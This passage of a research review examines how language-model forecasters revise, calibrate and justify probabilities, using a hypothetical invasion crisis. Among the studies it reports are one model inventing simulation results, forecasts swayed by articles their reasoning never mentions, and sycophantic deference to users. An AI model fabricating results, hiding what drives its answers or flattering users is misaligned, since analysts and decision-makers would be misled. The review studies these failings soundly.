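The output is also a probability rather than a yes or no, and the same model can give 22% on one run and 31% on the next, so one changed answer proves little. Karvonen and colleagues address this problem in ordinary conversations by picking one specific behaviour, sampling 30 responses to the original prompt and 30 to an edited one, and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, a Google model misstated the range of a function in a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For a conflict assessment, the behaviour could be giving a probability above 50%.

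They also point out that anyone with access to the model can change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. This seems to make asking the model unnecessary, but it works only once somebody has thought of the change. Nobody can try every conceivable report about Arvenia, and a model's own suggestions are a reasonable place to start. Most readers of an assessment will also have no access to the model that wrote it.

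Two models that agree today may respond differently to the same news. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports experiments in which models were given a record of coin tosses and then new tosses. Identical evidence could move two model states with the same current estimate by different amounts. So an experimenter can't tell from a model's 25% estimate alone how it would respond to a report of field hospitals.

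A different design could avoid some of these problems. In most forecasting systems the model reads all the evidence together, and a user can read its reasoning but, as *LEAP* (2026) points out, can't isolate the influence of a single item. In the LEAP system, the model judges each item separately and an explicit Bayesian formula combines the judgments, much as the CIA did in the 1970s. Once the model has judged a report of field hospitals, a user can calculate the report's effect on the forecast. The model would still have to give the report the same weight in March and in April.

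### Tests on forecasts

No published study seems to have asked a forecasting model what would change its forecast and then presented that evidence in a fresh context. Some studies come close to doing one half of this. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs a model to consider what would have to be true for its forecast to be wrong, but as a guard against confirmation bias, not as a prediction for others to check. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares a model's forecasts before and after it receives news, but does not first ask what would change them.

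Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a small model trained for forecasting on real questions about future events. They removed one news article at a time from its prompt and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so a reader would not have noticed that the article mattered.

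This is evidence of hidden influence, but it is probably weaker than it sounds. The researchers averaged only three forecasts per prompt, so some of the five-point shifts may be noise, in which case there would be no reason to expect the model's reasoning to change. They also never asked the model which articles it depended on.

They also did the reverse and added a fabricated article to each of 489 questions. The model accepted the article and openly cited it in 81% of cases, and accepted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. The model was usually open about the article's influence, but its readiness to accept fabricated articles is a problem for the fresh-context test. A model that treats any plausible article as strong evidence will change its forecast for almost any report, so nearly every condition it names will look valid. A test on Arvenia would need a control, such as another report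 of massed troops, written in the same style and at the same length as the one about field hospitals. If both reports raise the model's forecast from 25% to 55%, the field hospitals had no special effect.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used a control of this kind on forecasts of whether a clinical trial will finish or stop early. Two models read the plan for each of 250 trials, gave a probability, and quoted up to five passages as their evidence. Shen then deleted those passages and asked again. DeepSeek's v4-flash gave exactly the same probability as before in 37% of trials. On average, deleting the quoted passages moved its forecast 1.4 times as much as deleting random ones, compared with 1.2 times for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra.

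These figures are poor, and the models are recent. But trial plans often repeat themselves, so a deleted fact may have survived elsewhere in the text. Both models were also only modestly better than chance at this task, so they may not have depended much on any passage. When they estimated how many people a trial would enrol, the ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9. The test also deleted evidence the models had already read, whereas a falsification condition describes adding evidence that a model has only imagined.

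An agency that wanted to use such conditions now could test them before publishing the assessment. It would run the model on the original file, the file with the named report, and the file with a control report, perhaps 30 times each in fresh contexts, and flag every condition that failed. Deleting the flagged conditions automatically would be a mistake, because the error may be in the forecast. If field hospitals really are seven times as likely before an invasion, for example, a model that stays at 25% after reading about them should have raised its forecast. A pass applies only to the model tested, so an agency that switched to a newer model in April would have to retest its March conditions.

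## Whether models revise by the right amount when evidence arrives

A model can pass the fresh-context test and still revise by the wrong amount. Researchers judge revisions against a human crowd, Bayes' rule or the eventual outcome, and these standards can give different results for the same case.

Suppose a model reads that field hospitals have arrived and raises its forecast of an invasion by the end of April from 25% to 40%, as it had predicted it would. On a forecasting website, several hundred people's combined estimate rises from 25% to 42% on the same news, so the model's revision looks about right. In separate sessions, however, the model puts the chance of seeing the hospitals at 70% if an invasion is coming and 10% if it's a bluff. Those numbers imply a rise to 70%, so by that standard the model moved much too little. If April then ends without an invasion, the revision will have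 worsened the model's Brier score from 0.0625 to 0.16, so with hindsight it shouldn't have raised its forecast at all.

The crowd's forecast may be wrong or may have moved because of other news, and there is no informed crowd for a crisis that unfolds mostly in secret reports. Bayes' rule tests only whether a model's revision is consistent with its own beliefs. If a model wrongly believed that field hospitals were more likely during a bluff than before an attack, it would pass this test by lowering its forecast of an attack when it saw them. Scoring forecasts against outcomes mixes judgment with luck, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Luck averages out over hundreds of questions, but the score still reflects the starting forecast as well as the revision.

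### Compared with a crowd

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos describe EvolveCast, a test that uses the crowd's forecasts as its standard. It has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no question and a news article. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and each had at least 100 forecasts. To find relevant events, the researchers looked for new user comments, searched for news from the week before each comment, and kept the article that most resembled it. The model gave one probability as of the day the question opened and another as of the article's date, with the headline in its prompt.

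They chose not to judge models by the outcome, because doing so would penalize a model for reasonable doubt whenever an unlikely event happened. This is a good objection when there is only one question, but it is weaker for a large set, because over many questions a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by giving honest probabilities.

EvolveCast measures direction by labeling each change "up", "down" or "still" and checking whether the model's label matches the crowd's. It measures size by the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move in the right direction but far too little, though their figures only weakly support the claim about direction. The models' probabilities matched the crowd's direction in 22% to 35% of cases, and random guessing among the three labels would match in about a third. When the researchers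 asked for the direction instead of two probabilities, the two larger reasoning models reached 47% and 49%.

Part of the poor result may come from the measurement. The models answered on a scale of 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a shift of three percentage points, while any movement by the crowd counted as up or down. The crowd had also seen everything published between the two dates, while the model saw one headline. But when the models got all the collected headlines, the 49% fell to 44%. A squared difference also can't support "too little", because it doesn't show whether a change was too small or too large. Better evidence of under-reaction is that the larger reasoning models chose "still" too often when asked for a direction. The smallest one made the opposite mistake, often answering "up" when the crowd had gone down or hadn't moved.

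All six models were very small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) make a much newer comparison in *ForecastGym*. Starting on 14 September 2026, they recorded every two days what four web search services returned for 150 questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. After the questions had closed, they replayed the saved results to models released before the questions opened, so the models could not remember the outcomes or find them by searching.

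For one of these models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, they compared each revision with the change in the market price over the same days. They also varied what the model could see of its earlier work:

| What the model carried forward | Average revision | Same direction as the market | Size relative to the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last forecast, reasons and notes | 4.5 points | 59% | 0.76 |
| Last forecast and reasons | 4.9 points | 59% | 0.83 |
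| Nothing | 8.4 points | 50% | 1.24 |
| All evidence so far, but no forecast | 5.9 points | 49% | 0.91 |

The same model revised its forecasts less than the market did when it could see its last forecast, and more when it carried nothing forward. The average size of the revisions is also a poor guide on its own, because the model's revisions were closest in size to the market's when it had all the evidence but no earlier forecast, yet they matched the market's direction no more often than chance.

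Memory of earlier forecasts complicates the fresh-context test. A model that reads about field hospitals in a new session, with no record of its last forecast of 25%, may now give 55%. The same model may give only 40% in a system that keeps notes. An agency should therefore test its falsification conditions with the same memory the model will have in use.

### Compared with the model's own numbers

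A test based on Bayes' rule needs neither a crowd nor an outcome, only the probabilities the model itself assigns. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, turned this idea into a single score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). For two rival hypotheses, A and B, and a piece of evidence, they calculate two quantities:

expected update = log [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

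observed update = log [P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

The expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in the log odds. Under Bayes' rule they are equal. The BCC is the correlation between them over many cases, so 1 is the best possible score and 0 means no relationship.

In one case, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". The researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to each phrase as the next text, using a separate session for each measurement. Across 6,460 such cases, the BCC ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion weights. The BCC rose steadily with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was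 0.91.

However, the BCC is a correlation, so it ignores scale. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect BCC, so Imran and colleagues also report the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1. For the models whose slopes they list, it was between 0.30 and 0.48. At a slope of 0.48, a report of field hospitals with a likelihood ratio of 7 would raise a forecast from 25% to only about 46%, instead of 70%. If the model had said that such a report would raise its forecast above 50%, it would have been wrong.

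These models had only been pretrained, and the probability they assign to a phrase may be a poor measure of what they would forecast. The shortfall was also larger when the evidence was an improbable piece of text, so it may partly reflect the phrasing. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked chat models to state probabilities directly, on tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end. The models' typical error was between 20 and 45 percentage points, measured against the Bayesian answer implied by their own probabilities. Size made little difference, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as badly as a model with 14 billion weights. Larger models may therefore get better at ranking evidence by strength without getting much better at revising by the right amount.

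Coherence can also deteriorate as evidence accumulates. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), three models with 20 to 70 billion weights played repeated games against opponents of an unknown type. The researchers asked the models what they had inferred, and also trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to read an estimate from each model's internal activity. Early on, these internal estimates followed Bayes' rule better than the models' stated ones. But the internal estimates' BCC fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of a simple two-choice game, and by the third turn of a poker game and a word game. In the two-choice game, the largest model's revisions began at about the right size and then became too small.

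The probes also recovered an opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in between. If something similar happens in a long crisis, a model may give too little weight to a report from the middle weeks. But the players had no room to reason in the two-choice game, because the prompt required a one-letter answer.

Models revise their probabilities much more accurately when they are allowed to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and stated every relevant probability in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon strayed far from the correct ones. With reasoning, newer models came very close, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. In a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation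 but couldn't run one, and reported made-up results. Once it could run code, its answers were nearly correct.

So a current model with reasoning and a code tool can do the calculation, but in Arvenia's case nobody supplies the 0.7 and the 0.1. Filbry and colleagues tested a closer situation, a game of twenty questions in which the model itself judged how well each answer fitted each animal. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments for up to ten answers.

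The researchers also tested coherence on real forecasting questions about politics, economics and technology. If a model gives an invasion a 60% chance in one session and no invasion a 50% chance in another, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome that pays one dollar, collect $1.10 in total, and pay out one dollar whatever happens. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The researchers looked for probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, broad events rated less likely than narrower ones, and different probabilities for the same event when it was worded differently. When they asked each question in a separate session, almost every combination of model and rule failed in more than half the scenarios. When they asked the questions together, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the scenarios and a newer open model, Gemma 4, failed in one of 30.

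The March and April papers on Arvenia would normally come from separate sessions, so a difference between them may reflect this kind of inconsistency rather than the evidence that arrived in between.

### Compared with the outcome

On average, more evidence brings forecasts closer to what happens. In *Forecast-Dojo*, all 12 models improved between the first and last stages of an event when they could do research. Between consecutive forecasts, their Brier score improved by 0.071 where the most new evidence had appeared and by 0.007 where the least had.

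Whoever prepares the evidence can distort such results. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, increasingly detailed briefings on 40 questions that had already closed. A language model wrote the briefings. When it knew the outcome and was told not to reveal it, the seven models' average probability for the correct answer rose from 52% to 69%. When it didn't know the outcome, the average rose only to 57%.

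A search for obvious giveaways found them in under 2% of the first set of briefings, so the author's knowledge of the outcome must have influenced the briefings mostly through the choice and strength of evidence. It's also possible that an author who doesn't know the outcome writes weaker briefings. The study's conflict questions, on the number of violent events in the ACLED database, used only briefings by an author who knew the outcome, so the study probably overstates how much the models respond to evidence on those questions.

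Jenkins and Cardei also show why the size of an improvement is a bad way to rank models. A model that starts at 90% on the correct answer can gain only ten points, compared with fifty for a model that starts at 50%. If a straight line is fitted to a forecast that never falls across four levels of briefing, the line can rise per level by at most 0.4 times the gap between the starting forecast and 100%. A model that starts with a good forecast will therefore look unresponsive, however well it uses the evidence.

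Individual questions show mistakes that averages hide. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a question on whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September. With only a news archive to search, every model put the probability of a launch at 40% or less. With web search, four models put it between 50% and 75%. Two of them relied on a social media post about a ground station's schedule, although the head of the programme had more recently said the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. There was no launch by the deadline. A warning model that made the same mistake could give a rumour about railway timetables more weight than a reliable source in Arvenia's general staff.

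Models also under-react to decisive evidence. One of Tao and colleagues' questions would resolve yes only if the Panama Canal handled more than 225 ships in a week. All four models in the main comparison had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

The researchers used a model that knew the outcomes to diagnose the cases where forecasts trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasting models had never seen as to information they had misread. This is a reason to write falsification conditions even if models revise imperfectly, because the search system can then look for the evidence the conditions list, such as field hospitals.

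### Written belief states

If separate sessions produce inconsistent forecasts, a natural remedy is to give each session a written record of the last one. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that passes such a record from each step of its research to the next. The record, called a belief state, contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. After each search, the model rewrites the record and decides what to do next, for up to ten steps.

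Murphy tested the agent on 400 forecasts against an otherwise identical one without a belief state. He used the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The belief state raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash from 70.3 to 72.3. GPT-5.4 went from 71.2 to 70.8, which could be chance. Murphy doesn't know why the belief state helped only the Google models. One clue is that their repeated forecasts on the same market question became much more alike, while GPT-5.4's didn't.

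In one of his examples, an agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. In one run, the agent cut its forecast from 50% to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then raised the forecast to 65% when it found President Trump's executive order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 35, which seems high for evidence about a different website. The forecast stayed at 65% for seven more steps, then fell to 28% when the agent submitted its answer, because it finally gave weight to signs that WorldAtlas used static maps that people had to edit by hand.

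The last revision was a good one, but no single new report caused it. A reader wouldn't have predicted it from a list of falsification conditions, and it would appear unexplained in a log that ties every change to an event. Perhaps a log should have a separate category for changes that come from rethinking old evidence.

Murphy also tested whether a formula would revise forecasts better than the agent did. For each batch of search results, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. Murphy used the ratio of the two ratings as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule to update the forecast. On 80 questions, the best of several versions of the formula scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the agent's own revisions on the same evidence and 63.1 for ignoring the evidence.

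The best version gave each batch only about a third of its calculated weight, presumably because the batches overlapped. Murphy chose that fraction using the same 80 questions, which favoured the formula, but it still did worse. The result is better evidence about the ratings than about Bayes' rule, since a score for how "typical" a page of search results looks is a crude substitute for a likelihood. As in the LEAP system, a formula also lets readers see how much each item counted, and some agencies might accept a slightly worse forecast to be able to see this.

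Written records can also preserve mistakes. Before a decision by Norway's central bank in September 2026, all four models in the main *ForecastGym* comparison lowered their forecasts of an interest rate rise as they kept stressing weaker inflation in their notes. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised rates. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) found that two agents trained to maintain belief states became more confident during their research on all three sets of questions, but their forecasts didn't always improve.

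Murphy's belief state already contains most of what the second Arvenian analyst wrote. Its open questions resemble indicators, but the agent doesn't have to say how far each possible answer would move its forecast. Adding that requirement would be easy, and the agent could then compare its actual revision in the next session with the one it had predicted.

### Revision without new evidence

A forecast should stay roughly the same between reports, but repeating the question can be enough to change a model's answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers before settling, although it received no new information.

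A user's opinion is a stronger influence. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence justifies, is hard to measure because the user's opinion can itself be evidence. If the user is Belmark's military attaché and writes that an invasion is coming, a sensible forecaster might well raise the estimated probability of an invasion.

Atwell and colleagues separated the two effects by asking for the same probability in three ways. The first prompt gave only the evidence, the second added that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would happen, and the third replaced that name with "I". Any further shift between the second and third prompts comes from the opinion being the user's, and all six models in this comparison showed such a shift. The average shift would move a 25% forecast to about 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 38% for a Llama model with 3 billion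 weights, and 52% for one with 1 billion.

The control is imperfect because a model might reasonably assume that its user knows more about the case than a stranger does. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, gave the user's opinion little extra weight but changed its answer considerably in response to anyone's opinion, even though the prompt gave no reason to think the person knew anything.

The study also reports that sycophancy increased a model's Bayesian error when the model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. The increase is true almost by definition, since pushing an excessive revision further makes it worse. The reduction is more troubling in practice. Suppose a model should reach 70% by its own numbers after the hospitals arrive, but it stops at 40%. A worried analyst adds that she thinks the Arvenians are coming, and the model goes to 55%. The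 forecast has improved only because the model deferred to her, and a colleague who thought the Arvenians were bluffing might have pushed it down to 30%.

Atwell and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training the smallest Llama model. In one method, they collected the model's answers that best matched its own Bayesian calculation and trained it to give those answers whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The extra shift when the opinion was the user's fell by about nine tenths. But the shift when the opinion was a named stranger's, which had been close to zero, became large, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell by only a third. The model had mostly learned to treat users and strangers alike. A second method, which rewarded the more Bayesian of two answers, reduced the total effect by 40%.

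An analyst can run the same three-way check on an Arvenian forecast, with the hospital report in every prompt. If her own opinion moves the forecast more than the hospital report did, she should leave her opinion out when she asks for a new assessment.

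## Training people and models to give calibrated probabilities

A revision from 25% to 70% helps a reader only if both figures reflect what the forecaster believes. For decades, psychologists have trained people to give better probabilities, and researchers now train language models to do the same by scoring their forecasts against what happened. Both kinds of training need a score that a forecaster can't improve by exaggerating or hedging.

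### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose an analyst believes that the chance of an invasion is p but reports q. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, and (q − p)² is zero only if q = p, so any other report makes her expected score worse. If she believes 25% and reports 25%, her expected score is 0.1875. If she reports 5% to sound decisive, or 45% to cover herself, it rises to 0.2275.

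The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Its expected value is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which also peaks at q = p. The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If Arvenia invades, an analyst who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who said 0.1% gets 0.998, only slightly worse. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and an analyst who said 0% scores minus infinity. This score would make it easy to enforce Schweitzer's rule that CIA analysts should never enter a zero.

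Developers often train models on maths and factual questions with a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that estimates a 25% chance of invasion should then answer "no invasion", and its expected reward is 0.75 whether it adds "probably" or "certainly". The model loses nothing by claiming certainty, and it should always guess instead of saying that it doesn't know. A reward equal to the probability the model gave to the true outcome is worse, because it favours overconfidence. If the model reports a probability q of invasion, its expected reward is 0.25q + 0.75(1 − q), or 0.75 − 0.5q, which is highest when it reports 0%.

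### Training people

The best-known training for human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government from the early 2010s. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the project's tournament had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions. Some participants took a course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues reported in 2016 that the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four years of the tournament, compared with forecasters who had no training. That would change a score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19. The gain is modest but remarkable for such a short course, and none of the experiments on ACH found a comparable one.

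In a 2015 study, David Mandel gave 43 intelligence analysts brief instruction in Bayesian reasoning. Before the instruction, their probabilities for two categories that covered every possibility added up to well under 100%. Mandel taught them to draw a tree of whole numbers. For the variant of the Arvenian case that starts with a 20% chance of invasion, an analyst would imagine 100 such crises. Twenty end in invasion, and satellites spot field hospitals in 14 of those. Eighty are bluffs, and satellites spot hospitals in eight of those. Hospitals therefore appear in 22 crises, and the probability of invasion when they appear is 14 out of 22, or about 64%. This method gives the same answer as odds and likelihood ratios but needs only counting.

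After the instruction, the analysts' probabilities were more consistent with each other and with Bayes' rule. Mandel retested the analysts immediately, on problems that supplied all the numbers, so the study doesn't show that the skill lasts or that it improves forecasts of real events.

An agency can sometimes correct forecasts after they are made, without retraining the forecasters. In 2014 Mandel and Alan Barnes published an analysis of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but were underconfident, so their probabilities were too close to 50%. Making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. For instance, if events that analysts call 75% likely happen 90% of the time, an editor can change 75% to 90%.

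An agency that did this would also have to correct the falsification conditions. Suppose the correction turns 25% into 15% and 60% into 70%. An analyst who wrote that field hospitals would raise her estimate from 25% to 60% implied a likelihood ratio of 4.5. After the correction, the ratio is about 13. Either she underrated the evidence as well as her own judgment, or the correction doesn't suit that statement, and the agency couldn't tell which from past forecasts alone.

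### Adding confidence to the reward

Language models usually need the opposite correction, because rewards for right answers alone encourage overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence, q, and changed the reward to

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It isn't obvious that this is safe, because a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, report 0% confidence, and get a perfect Brier score. But if an answer has probability p of being right, an honest model can expect a reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p², so it still does best to choose the likeliest answer. The log score would break this. With an even chance of being right, a model could expect 0.5 + log 0.5, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. A forecasting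 question such as whether Arvenia will invade by 30 April doesn't have this problem, because the model can't choose which event to forecast.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

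| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and has a calibration error of 0.37 is giving confidence near 100% on almost every answer. Adding the Brier term in training removed nearly all of that error and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Prompting the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence reduced the error only to 0.34, so on this task prompting worked much less well than training.

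The result is less impressive than the calibration figures suggest, because most of the improvement in Brier score could have come from the model learning its average success rate. A model that was right 62% of the time and always said "62% sure" would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained only on correctness. The trained model did learn something more, because its confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones more often than chance would predict. On other datasets its errors were still large, and it sometimes gave competing answers confidences that added up to more than 100%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

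### Learning from resolved questions

HotpotQA questions have known answers. Forecasts are harder to learn from, because a good forecast can turn out badly and the reward may take months to arrive. Researchers avoid the wait by using already resolved questions and showing the model only material from before a chosen date.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 that a program had generated. The model read news headlines and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. They tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after the last training question had been resolved. The untrained model scored 0.215, and the combined forecast from seven training runs scored 0.190.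 That was better than OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but clearly worse than the market price (0.151). Calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Some of the improvement probably came from combining seven runs, since a single model trained on the 10,000 market questions alone scored 0.199.

The researchers trained the model on each question only once because it memorised the outcomes when questions were repeated. Their first training method also made the model very overconfident. For example, its output described President Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event as extremely unlikely, and gave this a probability of exactly zero. About 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

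The cause was a division step in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm many developers use to train models to reason. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the true chance of an invasion is 20%, and the model's two sampled forecasts are 15% and 25%. If Arvenia invades, the 25% forecast has the better Brier score, by 0.16. If it doesn't, the 15% forecast is better, by 0.04. Weighted by their probabilities, the two advantages balance (0.2 × 0.16 = 0.8 × 0.04), so the model stays at 20%, as it should. Dividing by the spread makes both advantages the same size. Because the lower forecast scores better four times out of five, training then pushes the model's forecasts towards zero.

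Removing the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts from 39% to 8%, but some answers then contained gibberish, so the researchers had to add penalties for it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result for questions with several possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

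*FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the 2025 model's training couldn't improve how it looked for information, because the model read headlines that others had collected. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion weights, to both search and forecast. They used 1,028 Polymarket events, and the model had to forecast most of them on several dates. On each date, it could search and read only the news published by then, and its reward was the Brier score of that date's forecast.

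On 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. The outcome it rated most likely was correct 51% of the time, up from 42%. Many of these questions have more than two outcomes, and the Brier score adds up the errors on every outcome, so scores are much higher than in yes-or-no tests. The untrained model did barely better than giving every outcome the same probability, which would have scored 0.771. The researchers also had one version of the model read evidence that another version had collected, and found that the trained model was better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

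Training on several dates worked better than training on one. This is the closest outcome-based training has come to teaching models to revise their forecasts, because a model can be rewarded on the same event for a low forecast before the field hospitals arrive and a higher one afterwards, provided that such evidence usually precedes an invasion. But each forecast is scored separately, and the model is not rewarded for saying on 1 March what it would conclude from a report on 14 March.

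*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports a rival result from the same month that is probably weaker than its abstract suggests. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights was trained to search the web, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and a Brier reward. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, for about 5% of the cost. A gap that small on so few questions is almost certainly noise. If this is the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, both models also did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. The questions may have been unusually hard, and the cost saving is real in any case.

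Outcomes are a noisy training signal, so some researchers reward the reasoning instead. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, another language model graded each stage of the forecasting model's research on 15 criteria, without knowing the outcome. The criteria covered the searches, the reliability of the evidence, the handling of competing scenarios, whether changes in probability reflected the evidence, and the accuracy of the model's notes. The model received a reward of −1 if it invented facts or distorted its notes, however good the rest of its work was.

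The researchers justified this with 150 research runs on 30 questions. Runs with flawed reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without detected flaws, which the researchers took to mean that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. The result could equally mean that the flaws didn't matter much, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The trained model, again a Qwen with 35 billion weights, nevertheless beat both its untrained version and GPT-5.5 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public statistics. Its Brier score was 0.151, compared with 0.198 for the untrained model and 0.184 for GPT-5.5. On 126 Polymarket questions it improved from 0.221 to 0.147, but more than three quarters of that gain came before any reinforcement learning, from a better note-keeping system and from imitating example runs.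 A second version, trained with the same rewards and a different algorithm, did less well, scoring 0.176 on ForecastBench and 0.160 on Polymarket. The method looks promising, but differences of this size on a few hundred questions aren't reliable evidence of which ingredient works.

Correcting a model's probabilities afterwards, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts, costs much less than training the model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes one such correction that beat training designed for forecasting, and calls for a comparison in which both get the same data, model and computing budget. But Murphy found no clear overall gain from this kind of correction for an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because its forecasts were already fairly well calibrated.

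### Models against expert forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on the mix of questions in the main benchmarks. The strongest evidence comes from live tournaments, where participants make their forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It scores each question as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost by 20 points a question, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 50% and giving it 41%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that by summer 2026 the bots lost by only 0.26 points, comparable to the difference between 50% and 49.9% and far too small to distinguish from chance. Four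 of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. Several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in tournaments such as the Good Judgment Project's. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets.

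The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with the newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving machines are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists this weakness. The Metaculus comparison avoids it because people and bots answered the same questions at nearly the same time, and its result is in the same direction as the institute's.

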